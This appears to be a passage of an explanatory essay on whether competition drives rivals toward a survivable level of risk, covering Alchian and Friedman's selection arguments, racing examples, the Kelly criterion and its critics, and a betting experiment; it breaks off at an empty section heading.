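# Why competitors settle on an acceptable level of risk, and when they do not

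## The argument that competition settles how much risk is taken

Rivals who have never agreed on a safety standard may still end up taking similar risks. One explanation, found in economics, biology and game theory, is that competition produces this result without anyone having to choose the level of risk or know what it is. On this account, rivals who risk too much fail and those who risk too little lose ground to bolder ones, so those who remain take a level of risk somewhere in between.

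Charles Darwin said he was inspired by Thomas Malthus's essay on population, but natural selection did not become a working argument in economics until after the Second World War, as Blume and Easley (2008) recount in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. Economists took it up in a dispute about firms. Critics of the standard theory said that managers lacked the information and tools to find the most profitable course of action. Economists at Chicago answered that managers did not need them, because market forces would favour the firms that came closest to that course, however they had found it.

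The argument about risk has the same build. A competitor's *risk level* is how much it stakes, or the chance of failure it accepts, in each round. *Ruin* is a loss after which it cannot play again. The premises are these:

1. Taking more risk brings an advantage over rivals for as long as nothing goes wrong.
2. Past some level, extra risk brings ruin so often that the advantage no longer makes up for it.
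3. Below some level, a competitor forgoes so much that rivals overtake it.
4. The contest repeats over many rounds, under conditions that stay roughly the same.
5. A failure hurts the competitor that took the risk and nobody else, and the others can see it happen.
6. Survivors expand into the places of those that drop out, or newcomers fill those places by imitating the survivors.

Therefore, after enough rounds, the risk levels of the competitors still in play cluster in a band between the ruinous and the uncompetitive.

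Competitors can gain an advantage by taking risks and can be ruined by taking too much, which makes a middle range of risk possible. Repeated competition gives both pressures time to affect how much risk competitors take. If failures hurt somebody else instead, a competitor that misjudged would carry on as before. The premises don't determine where the middle range lies or how wide it is.

### A racing season

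A racing driver must be fast and must also finish. In Formula One, drivers collect points over a season. Lando Norris won the 2025 championship with 423 points to Max Verstappen's 421, although Verstappen won the most races, according to India Today NE's *Abu Dhabi Déjà Vu* (2025). Verstappen won eight races and Norris won seven. CNews' *Formule 1 : Max Verstappen remporte le dernier Grand Prix à Abou Dhabi* (2025) called Norris the most consistent driver of the year, with 18 podium finishes in 24 races. These results do not prove that Norris took fewer risks. Verstappen fell behind early in the season, which a slow car could explain as well as accidents could.

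The points scale does show how a middle level can come out ahead. Third place earned Norris 15 points in the last race of 2025. A win is worth 25 and fourth place 12, on the figures in Indulgexpress' *2026 F1 standings* (2026). Suppose, with invented chances of crashing, that three drivers keep to one style each for 24 races:

| Style | Chance of crashing out | Points when the driver finishes | Average per race | Season |
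|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 12 (fourth) | 12 | 288 |
| Measured | 10% | 15 (third) | 13.5 | 324 |
| Bold | 50% | 25 (win) | 12.5 | 300 |

The measured driver wins the title on average. But if the bold driver's chance of crashing falls from 50% to 40%, the bold style yields 360 points and beats both of the others. The bold and measured styles break even at 46%. The best level of risk therefore depends on how steeply danger rises with speed, which the bare argument leaves out.

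In this example, a driver who crashes loses one race. Ruin would be an injury that ends the driver's career. Points add up from race to race, whereas wealth multiplies from round to round. The share of wealth to stake each round for the highest long-run growth rate has an exact value, called the Kelly fraction.

### Foresight, learning and selection

Drivers might arrive at the measured style by calculating, by changing their ways after a few crashes, or because teams stop hiring drivers who lack it. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) distinguish similar explanations for why markets might look rational. Firms may optimise with full knowledge, they may learn to do so, or markets may retain only the firms that behave as if they did. These three routes require very different things of the competitors.

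Foresight is the most demanding way for competitors to arrive at a level of risk. *A mathematical model for optimal breakaways in cycling* (Chico-Vázquez and Griffiths, 2025) shows what it would involve for a cyclist deciding when to leave the main pack and how hard to ride alone. The rider weighs the time gained on the pack against the probability of crashing, with the balance set by a number β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the rider cares only about avoiding a crash, and at β = 1 only about the winning margin. To use the model, a rider needs the odds of a crash, the drag at each position in the pack and an energy budget for the whole race. A rider leading late in a long tour has much to lose and should choose a low β. This complicates the argument, because riders who all calculate perfectly may still choose different levels of risk if their standings in the race differ.

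Calculation has a deeper difficulty, which Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, takes from the economist Gerhard Tintner. Under uncertainty, each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads overlap. One choice may have a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, and neither can be said to maximise profit until somebody adds a preference between spreads. Foresight therefore requires an attitude to risk as well as knowledge of the odds. However, it is the only way to reach an acceptable level of risk without somebody failing first.

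*Learning* is a change in a competitor's behaviour in response to its own or others' results. It requires less knowledge but more favourable circumstances. The competitor must survive its mistakes or observe other people's, and must be able to tell success from failure. Alchian adds that trial and error reaches the best level only if small improvements lead all the way there, with no step that makes things worse. He compares the learner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock and never reach the top of the mound. He thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against economic life meeting these conditions, and held that in a changing environment trial and error becomes a matter of "survival or death". Imitation is easier because a firm can copy whatever successful firms have in common, though it may copy the wrong thing.

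*Selection* is a change in the mix of competitors that happens because some grow and others disappear. Nobody has to change their behaviour or understand the process. Selection requires variety, because a risk level that nobody tries cannot spread. Competitors must also keep to their habits long enough for the results to take effect, and good results must lead to growth. Blume and Easley describe two ways that losses can push a firm out. The firm can use up the retained earnings it relies on for finance, or it can become unable to raise money from investors.

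Learning and selection usually operate together, at different speeds. Blume and Easley expect learning to drive the result in a small, slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, where word may spread faster than houses change hands. In well-developed financial markets they expect selection to drive it, because wealth moves between traders faster than the traders learn. The difference matters most when conditions change, because a competitor with foresight can adjust before the first accident, while under selection alone old habits persist until enough of the competitors who hold them have failed.

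### Alchian and Friedman on survival

Alchian's paper is the classic case for selection without foresight. He argued that firms survive if they make a profit, whatever their reasoning or motive. To isolate the point, he imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them wise, though they were lucky. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed course.

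In this process, positive profits go to firms that do better than their actual competitors, even if all of them could do better. Selection can therefore only pick out the best level of risk among those being tried, so if every driver in a championship is timid, the winner will be timid too.

Alchian also wrote that the greater the uncertainty, the greater the possibility that profits go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts. He illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are first level again after the opening toss. On Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen are still playing after a thousand years. A firm's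 long survival is therefore weak evidence of good judgement without knowing how many firms started and how much they risked.

The argument's conclusion that competitors cluster around an acceptable level of risk describes them only after many rounds. Suppose a thousand bold competitors each face a 10% chance of ruin in every round, and a thousand careful ones face a 1% chance. After ten rounds, about 349 of the bold and 904 of the careful are left. If boldness brings high returns, the richest competitors at that point may all be bold, and newcomers who imitate them will copy a habit that is disappearing. An observer at round ten could therefore easily report the opposite of the argument's conclusion. By round fifty, about 5 of the bold and 605 of the careful are left.

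Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that a firm prospers and gains the resources to expand when it happens to act as an informed firm maximising its returns would, whether its behaviour is decided by habit, chance or anything else. Otherwise it loses resources and survives only if somebody adds more from outside. He concluded that economists may treat the surviving firms as if they maximised returns. He compared this to predicting an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player solves the equations of motion, although the player does not actually do so.

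Alchian's argument requires only that surviving firms beat their actual rivals, while Friedman's requires that they come close to the best possible. In 1951 Stephen Enke tried to connect the two. He argued that where firms compete actively, the standard for survival rises in the long run until the only firms left are those that have come near the optimum through skill or luck. That is plausible for a crowded trade with many entrants, but less so for a contest among a handful of firms. In 1957 Tjalling Koopmans objected to the method itself. He held that if selection is the reason for believing in maximisation, economists should build their theory on selection and find out what it implies, since it may lead to maximisation only in certain circumstances. His objection has force for risk, because the level of risk that earns the most on average need not be the level that best protects a firm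 from ruin, and later formal tests of Friedman's claim support this.

### Kinds of risk and kinds of failure

Alchian's travellers also illustrate two kinds of risk. Under *independent risk*, chance decides each competitor's outcome separately, as when one car has a puncture and the others drive on. A *common risk* is a single event that decides the outcome for all competitors at once, as when the petrol moves to another road and everyone on the old road stops. Independent risk gradually eliminates reckless competitors and leaves others to compare them with. Under common risk, all the competitors can look sound for years and then fail on the same day.

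A *private failure* harms only the competitor who fails, as when a driver spins alone into the gravel and loses his own race. Premise 5 assumes that failures are of this kind. A *shared failure* also harms rivals or bystanders. Khaleej Times' *Antonelli's brilliance and the big F1 talking points* (2026) reported that George Russell led from pole position in Qatar in 2026 until debris from Arvid Lindblad's opening-lap crash wrecked the floor of his car. Russell lost performance although he had no part in the crash.

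In Chico-Vázquez and Griffiths's model of such spillovers, riders ahead of a crash escape it, and a rider *n* places behind the one who starts it falls with probability e^(−ωn), where a smaller ω means the crash spreads further. With ω at 0.5, a value they use, the next rider falls about 61% of the time and the rider five places back about 8%. Selection among these riders therefore depends partly on where they happened to be when the crash began.

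A *terminal failure* is a shared failure that leaves nobody to learn from it or to replace those lost. For example, households on an island without outside contact might compete to clear land by burning, and one fire might destroy all the food before winter. If everyone dies before spring, there are no survivors to imitate and no newcomers to take over the land.

### Survivable and tolerable

Calling the resulting risk level "acceptable" can mean that a competitor who runs this risk can stay in the contest, or that the people exposed to the risk are willing to live with it, given what they get in return. The argument's premises concern the first meaning, though the everyday use of the word suggests the second.

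The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial risk in Britain, distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and to keep reducing it where possible. To accept a risk is to take it pretty well as it is. In either case, the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, with experts advising them. People demand that the risks others impose on them be very low compared with the risks they choose for themselves. By HSE's figures, somebody who chooses to climb rocks alone for five hours every weekend runs a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100.

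The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff doubted that a level of risk could be acceptable in itself. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) pointed out that people choose courses of action and take the risks along with the benefits. A driver may accept extra danger to pass a slow car but refuse the same danger when they would lose nothing by waiting. Fischhoff proposed that a technology has a societally acceptable level of risk only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. A large total gain would not be enough if some people lost. A fixed limit on risk at a factory's boundary makes no distinction between a worker who lives by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute and a child whose parents could not afford to move away. Fischhoff distinguished between them because only the worker gets something in return for the risk.

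Competition involves no such test, because a competitor's survival depends on its own gains and losses. Harm to others affects its survival only if a court, an insurer or angry customers turn that harm into a cost for the competitor, and the six premises do not include this mechanism. HSE gives the example of a dam, which imposes risk on people nearby while people further away share the benefits. In 1963 water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people. A dam-building firm might survive for generations while running a small yearly chance of such an event, even if the people downstream never found that risk tolerable.

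The argument therefore shows at most that competitors settle on a survivable level of risk, and even then "survivable" describes the group better than its members. Of the thousand careful competitors with a 1% chance of ruin per round, about 395 are ruined by the fiftieth round.

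## Why taking too much risk loses over many rounds

A competitor can lose by taking too much risk even when every risk is worth taking on its own and no failure is final. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor who knows this can bet on heads at even money as often as they like. Each dollar staked returns two dollars or nothing, for an average gain of 20 cents. The bettor has no rivals and decides only how much to stake on each toss.

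Suppose the bettor starts with $100 and always stakes half of what they have. A win turns $100 into $150, and a loss then leaves $75. One win and one loss, in either order, cost a quarter of the money. Heads come up more often than tails, but not often enough to make up for this. Over ten tosses with six heads and four tails, the $100 shrinks to about $71. A bettor who stakes a fifth each time has about $122 after the same ten tosses.

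### How fast the money grows

Let *f* be the share of wealth that the bettor stakes. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so after *W* wins and *L* losses the starting sum has grown by a factor of (1 + *f*)^W × (1 − *f*)^L. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, and a sum divided by the number of tosses is an average. As the tosses mount up, the share of wins settles at 0.6 and the share of losses at 0.4. The average growth of the logarithm of wealth per round, which is the long-run growth rate, therefore settles at

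g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f). It is zero where 0.6(1 − f) equals 0.4(1 + f), which happens at f = 0.2, so the Kelly fraction for this coin is 20%. At that stake, wealth grows by about 2% per toss and doubles about every 34 tosses. Growth slows at larger stakes and reaches zero at about 39%. Above that, wealth shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favourable.

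Starting from $100, the results after 100 tosses are:

| Share staked | Long-run growth per toss | Wealth if 60 tosses are heads | Average wealth over all possible runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.9% | $240 | $270 |
| 10% | +1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | +2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 30% | +1.5% | $437 | about $34,000 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | about $220,000 |
| 50% | −3.3% | $3 | about $1.4 million |

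Sixty heads is the middle result, so the third column gives the median bettor's wealth. The last column keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky runs end with enormous sums that pull up the average. Somebody who looks only at the average would raise the stake beyond the one in the bottom row.

At the extreme, a bettor stakes everything on every toss. Expected wealth then grows by a factor of 1.2 per toss, or by a factor of about 38 over 20 tosses. But a single tail leaves the bettor with nothing, and the chance of 20 heads in a row is about 1 in 27,000. All of the expected wealth comes from that one case, in which $100 becomes about $105 million. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, call staking everything the obvious answer but point out an obvious flaw, which is that a bettor with a chance *p* of winning each toss is broke within *n* tosses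 with probability 1 − p^n.

### Kelly's rule and Breiman's theorems

The rule came out of research on telephone lines. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything and double their money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but a gambler who keeps doing this is certain to go broke. Kelly showed that at even money, wealth grows fastest when the fraction staked equals the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, which for the 60% coin is 60% − 40% = 20%. The best growth rate, with logarithms to base two, equals the rate in bits at which the wire carries information, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had defined it. For a wire that is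 right 60% of the time, this is about 0.029 bits per game.

At other odds, the Kelly fraction is the average profit per dollar staked divided by the odds. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, gives the example of bets that return $1.14 per dollar on average. At even odds the bettor should stake 14% of their wealth, but at odds of 5 to 1 only 2.8%, because that bet loses far more often.

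The rule assumes that the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, because his gains add up rather than compound. Over many weeks, he is certain to get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

Kelly compared only gamblers who keep to one fixed rule for their stakes, and he compared them by growth rate, which is a coarse measure. Finkelstein and Whitley point out that a fortune that never changes has the same long-run growth rate as one that reaches e^√n after *n* rounds, because √n/n falls towards zero. Yet after 10,000 rounds the second fortune is e^100 times the first.

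In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman avoided this problem by comparing the fortunes themselves, and he allowed the rival bettor to change stakes at will. He proved that the rival's fortune, divided by the Kelly bettor's, settles at a finite limit whose average is at most one. If the rival's way of betting does not come close to Kelly's in the long run, the Kelly bettor ends up infinitely far ahead. Breiman also showed that, as a target fortune rises without limit, no strategy reaches it faster on average than Kelly's, apart from technical exceptions.

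The bolder of two bettors can have the higher average wealth and still do no better in this comparison. If one bettor stakes half and another stakes a fifth on the same toss of the 60% coin, the bolder one has 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times as much as the other after heads, and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as much after tails. Weighted by their chances, these ratios average exactly one. The inverse ratio, the careful bettor's wealth divided by the bolder one's, averages 1.12 per toss. Finkelstein and Whitley proved that this second average is always at least one, and that it equals one only when the two bettors are in effect doing the same thing.

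These theorems don't establish how long the long run is. On the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor, who stakes a fifth, is ahead of a bettor who stakes half about 62% of the time after ten tosses and about 94% of the time after a hundred. Against a bettor who stakes only a tenth, the Kelly bettor is ahead about 70% of the time after a hundred tosses, and it takes about a thousand to reach 94%. In this game, the disadvantage of betting too much therefore appears much sooner than that of betting too little. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who used the rule to size his blackjack bets, conceded that theorists had not yet worked out how quickly the advantage appears in real investments. Thorp (1971) wrote in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* that much work remained before the rule would be useful to portfolio managers and "not merely valuable".

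### Why practitioners stake less

When gains and losses come in many small steps, as they do for a shareholder, the growth rate has a simpler form. Let μ be the average return above the safe rate of interest and σ² the variance of returns. Somebody who puts a share *f* of their wealth into the investment, and keeps that share constant, adds to their growth rate

fμ − f²σ²/2.

The gain from a larger stake rises in proportion to the stake, while the growth lost to ups and downs rises with the square of the stake. Growth peaks at f = μ/σ², the Kelly fraction. At exactly twice that stake the gain and the loss cancel, so the bettor bears large swings in wealth that grows no faster than money left in the bank. For the coin, growth falls to zero at a stake of 38.9%, close to twice the Kelly fraction, which is 40%.

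The growth curve is flat near its top, so betting less than the Kelly fraction gives up relatively little growth. Betting half the Kelly fraction gives three-quarters of the highest growth rate with half the volatility. In the continuous form, the chance that an investor's wealth will at some point fall to half its starting level is 1 in 2 at the full Kelly fraction and 1 in 8 at half of it.

Overestimating the odds of winning is more dangerous than underestimating them. Suppose a bettor stakes 20% because they believe a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. Their stake is twice the correct one, and their wealth slowly shrinks. A more cautious bettor who staked 10% would happen to have chosen the optimal amount. If the coin instead lands heads 65% of the time, the wealth of the bettor who stakes 20% still grows, but more slowly than it could.

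Uncertainty alone does not lower the stake that maximises expected growth. The formula for g is linear in the probability of heads, so a bettor who thinks 55% and 65% equally likely, and who learns nothing along the way, should still stake 20%. The reason to stake less is that estimates are usually biased. A bettor who picks the most promising of many possible bets will tend to choose those whose chances they have overrated. Estimates also rely on past records, which cannot include large losses that have not happened yet.

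Results vary widely even when bettors know the odds. Ziemba reports a simulation, run 1,000 times, in which bettors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets in a row, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake. The median full Kelly bettor finished with $17,269 and the median half Kelly bettor with $8,043. But 13% of the full Kelly bettors finished with no more than the $1,000 they started with, compared with fewer than 5% of the half Kelly bettors, and the unluckiest full Kelly bettor finished with $18.

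Ziemba names John Maynard Keynes, Warren Buffett and George Soros as investors who behaved as if they were betting close to the full Kelly amount, because they held very large positions in few assets and had volatile returns. Their success is weak evidence for the Kelly rule, because such a list would leave out anyone who bet the same way and failed.

How far below the Kelly fraction to bet depends on how much the bettor minds swings in wealth. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the average growth of the logarithm of wealth by its standard deviation. For the 60% coin, this ratio rises as the stake gets smaller, so maximizing it means not betting at all. That seems too strict, because it rules out even a one-cent bet on a favourable coin.

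### Ruin that ends play

Someone who stakes a fixed share below 100% never reaches zero if money can be divided without limit. According to Thorp, such a bettor's wealth grows without limit if the share is below the critical fraction, falls towards zero if it is above, and swings for ever between huge sums and almost nothing if it is exactly equal. The critical fraction is 38.9% for this coin, and Breiman credits the concept to Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. In practice, money can't be divided below a cent and firms have bills to pay, so a bettor or firm that loses enough can no longer play.

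A sudden total loss works differently, because it can strike a competitor that has been growing all along. Let q_t be the chance of ruin in round *t* for a competitor that has survived until then. The chance of surviving *T* rounds is the product

(1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_T).

If every q_t is below one, the limit of this product, which is the chance of surviving forever, is positive when the risks have a finite sum and zero when they do not. Because −ln(1 − q) is always at least *q*, an infinite sum of risks sends the logarithm of the survival chance to minus infinity. If the sum is finite, the risks must eventually stay below one half, where −ln(1 − q) is at most 2*q*, so the logarithm stays finite.

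If the risk of ruin in each round is constant, however small, its sum over endless rounds is infinite and ruin is eventually certain. At 1% per round, the chance of survival falls below one half after 69 rounds and below 1% after 459. At 0.1% per round, it takes about ten times as many rounds to fall to these levels. Thorp notes the same result for investors who face a constant positive chance of losing everything in each period.

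To have a chance of surviving for ever, a competitor must reduce its risk of ruin towards zero fast enough. If the chance of ruin is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving *T* rounds is 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero as *T* grows. If the chances of ruin are the squares of those numbers, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is one half. A competitor that starts with a 1% risk and halves it every round has about a 98% chance of surviving for ever.

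A competitor who faces the same chance of ruin in every round, however small, can't expect to survive indefinitely. This matters less in a contest of known length. Someone who faces a one in a million chance of ruin in each of 50 rounds is very unlikely to be ruined.

A competitor can also protect itself if it can keep something in reserve. The Kelly bettor survives losing the whole stake because they kept 80% of their wealth out of the bet. But if some event can wipe out the reserve as well, the expected logarithm of wealth is minus infinity at every stake, so the rule no longer ranks one stake above another.

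### What people did with the coin

Half an hour of betting on the 60% coin should be long enough to show whether competitors easily find the right stake by trial and error. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 61 people each received $25 and had thirty minutes to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Players could stake any amount they had on heads or tails. They kept their final balance, up to a limit of $250 that the experimenters revealed only to those who came close to it.

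Of these players, 28% went bust and 21% reached the limit. One third finished with less than they had been given. Haghani and Dewey calculated by simulation that a player who staked a constant share between 10% and 20% would have reached the limit about 95% of the time.

Players made different mistakes. Eighteen of them bet all their money on a single toss. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and those who did so often were more likely to do it just after a run of heads. Some raised their bets after losses to win the money back, while others bet small constant amounts. The average bet was 15% of the player's money, which is close to ideal, but individual bets varied from too small to too large, and these errors ruined some players. Only five players had heard of Kelly's rule, and one of them barely doubled his money while another broke even.

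Haghani and Dewey found errors of similar size throughout the half-hour and no sign that players converged on good play. This is evidence that people don't learn quickly from their own results, at least where luck hides the connection between a decision and its outcome. The experiment doesn't show what people would do with their savings. The $25 was a gift and a small part of anyone's wealth, so it was reasonable to be bolder with it than with a whole fortune. The best strategy is also different when the goal is to multiply one's money by ten within half an hour rather than to grow it indefinitely. In the simulations, a player who always staked 40%, enough to make long-run growth negative, still reached $250 about 70% of the time, as often as a player who staked 5%. Breiman likewise found that the strategy with the best chance of reaching a target in a fixed number of tosses differs from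 Kelly's.

### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, wrote on Twitter in December 2020 that he would stake more than Kelly's rule allows, because the value he put on money was closer to linear than logarithmic. He planned to give his fortune away, and the second billion dollars donated to large causes may do nearly as much good as the first.

In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried in an interview about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the worlds did not interact, and would keep playing double or nothing. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

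Each round of Cowen's game raises expected value by 2%. After twenty rounds, expected value is up by about 49%, but the chance of having anything left is about 1 in 700,000. Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to stop, because another round always raises it, yet a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. To avoid this, the player needs to fix a last round in advance or have some aim besides expected value.

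FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. The collapse fits the mathematical prediction for somebody who keeps staking too much, but it doesn't settle how much people should stake, because FTX also passed its customers' money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

### Whether growth is a rational aim

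Kelly's and Breiman's theorems describe what happens to money, but the economist Paul Samuelson disputed for decades whether people should want what the rule delivers. In expected utility theory, utility is a number representing how much a person values each level of wealth, and the rational choice is the one with the highest average utility. A Kelly bettor acts like somebody whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, and Samuelson saw no reason why other people should copy that bettor.

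Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, accepted that in a long sequence the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer than others. But he denied that this makes the strategy best, or even nearly best, for everyone who plays a long but finite game. His counter-examples use utilities proportional to a power of wealth, which can be illustrated with the 60% coin. Somebody whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake about 38% on every toss, although wealth barely grows in the long run at that stake. If utility is minus one divided by wealth, the best stake is about 10%. If it is wealth to the power 0.6, the best stake is about 47%, even though wealth then almost certainly shrinks towards zero in the long run. For this person, the rare fortunes outweigh the usual losses at every finite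 length of play.

Samuelson made the same point in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years* (2011, also a reprint), which he wrote almost entirely in words of one syllable. He granted that the Kelly player will almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

Thorp agreed that the inference Samuelson attacked was false, and said he had already shown this for one of Samuelson's utilities. He defended the rule as a way to almost surely end up with more wealth than those who bet differently, and to reach a large target quickly. He considered these goals suitable for many investors, including most managers of institutional funds, but not for all. Competition adds another reason to care about growth. If a competitor's place in the contest depends on its wealth, growth affects who remains in the contest, whatever utilities the competitors have.

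Samuelson also objected that a preference for whichever option is more likely to come out ahead can be circular. Thorp illustrates this with three dice. The first has a 3 on every face. The second has four 4s and two 1s, and beats the first die 2/3 of the time. The third has two 5s and four 2s, and beats the second die 5/9 of the time. Yet the first die beats the third 2/3 of the time. Thorp replied that the circularity disappears if the preferred option must be almost certain to come out ahead, not just more likely to. If A almost certainly beats B and B almost certainly beats C, then A almost certainly beats C. In a finite game this holds approximately, since the chance that A fails to beat C is at most the sum of the small chances that A fails to beat B and that B fails to beat C.

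The physicist Ole Peters tried to justify maximising growth without appealing to tastes. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible outcomes at one moment. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because a bettor who stakes half gains 10% per toss on average over all outcomes but loses about 3.3% per toss over time. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that careful attention to this difference resolves many puzzles in economics. He argues that people should maximise growth over time because they live through only one sequence of events. This means following Kelly's rule when gains multiply and maximising the expected gain when they add up, as they do for Kelly's gambler with one dollar a week to bet.

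In the earlier paper *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters applied the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century mathematician who proposed logarithmic utility. Peters argued that Bernoulli had unknowingly replaced an average over outcomes with growth over time. Bernoulli also accepted a square-root utility, which has no such connection with growth. Peters warned that people can justify reckless behaviour by abusing the freedom to choose a utility. The person who stakes 47% of their wealth on every toss is an example of what he objects to.

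Three economists, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), rejected Peters's criticism of economics in the same journal, in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*. Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reports their verdict that his work rests entirely on elementary misunderstandings. The economists have the better case on the central point. Expected utility theory ranks the possible final outcomes of a choice, however they come about, and does not assume that averages over time equal averages over outcomes. The bettor with square-root utility can fully understand ergodicity and still stake 38%. Peters needs to explain why this bettor, who knows the odds and will play a finite number of rounds, should care about growth over endless time. The fact that people live only once does not explain this, because a person with one life can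 still weigh the different ways it might go.

Peters's theory may do better as a description of behaviour. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which the same people faced gambles that multiplied their wealth and gambles that added to it. Their choices resembled logarithmic utility in the multiplicative gambles and linear utility in the additive ones, as maximising growth over time would require. A fixed utility function can't explain that shift. But many of Haghani and Dewey's players bet wildly in a game where gains also multiply, so people do not reliably find the growth-maximising stake when they must decide how much to bet.

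An older dispute is about whether the long run should change anyone's attitude to a single bet. Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused one toss but was willing to take a hundred. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, which is more than 99.9% likely. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy of large numbers. If the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach, he would refuse the hundredth toss. The ninety-ninth would then be the last, so he should refuse that too, and so on back to the first. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, replied that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility theory, since not everyone would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth.

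The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) uses the long run to challenge Lara Buchak's theory that rational people may give more weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble than their utilities imply. People make many risky choices over a lifetime. If someone who follows Buchak's theory judges each choice as part of the whole series, the good and bad luck largely cancel, and they end up choosing almost as expected utility theory recommends. If they judge each choice alone, they may turn down bets one by one that they would gladly accept as a package, which makes it hard to say that they have a steady attitude to risk.

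Thoma's case for accepting favourable bets is compatible with Kelly's mathematical case against staking too much on them, because good and bad luck cancel out as she describes only if the outcomes are added together and each is small compared with the total. A bettor who stakes one dollar on each of a hundred tosses of the 60% coin finishes behind less than 2% of the time. If they stake half their wealth on each toss instead, they finish behind about 76% of the time after a hundred tosses and about 98% after a thousand.

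## Which risk level takes over a market

A bettor who stakes too little on the 60% coin still gets richer, just more slowly than they could. Once there are rivals, slow growth becomes a handicap, because a competitor's place in a market depends on its wealth relative to theirs. Suppose that A and B start with equal wealth and bet on the same tosses. Each toss multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by A's growth factor divided by B's. The logarithm of the ratio therefore changes, on average, by the difference between their long-run growth rates, and after *T* tosses the ratio is typically about

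e^((g_A − g_B)T).

If one competitor's wealth keeps growing even slightly faster than everyone else's, that competitor eventually holds nearly all the wealth. The table shows seven bettors who each start with $1, in a run where exactly 60% of the tosses land heads.

| Share staked | Wealth after 300 tosses | Share of all wealth after 300 | Share of all wealth after 1,000 | Tosses for wealth to halve relative to the 20% bettor's |
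|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | 1% | under 0.1% | 61 |
| 10% | $91 | 8% | 0.4% | 136 |
| 15% | $286 | 24% | 18% | 540 |
| 20% | $420 | 36% | 64% | – |
| 25% | $283 | 24% | 17% | 520 |
| 30% | $84 | 7% | 0.3% | 129 |
| 40% | $0.48 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 31 |

After 300 tosses, the 5% bettor has multiplied their money by 14 but owns almost none of the market's wealth, while the bettors who stake 15% and 25% together still own nearly half. Selection slows down near the Kelly fraction because the growth rate barely changes with the stake there, so the market narrows to a range of risk levels long before a single one takes over. A bettor who stakes 19%, for example, would need about 13,000 tosses for their wealth to halve relative to the Kelly bettor's.

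Luck widens the band because the fixed stake that would have done best in hindsight varies from run to run. That stake equals the share of heads minus the share of tails, and over 300 tosses it falls between about 14% and 26% in roughly two runs out of three. Even after 540 tosses, the 15% bettor is ahead of the 20% bettor in about 28% of runs.

### Types of firm that can fail

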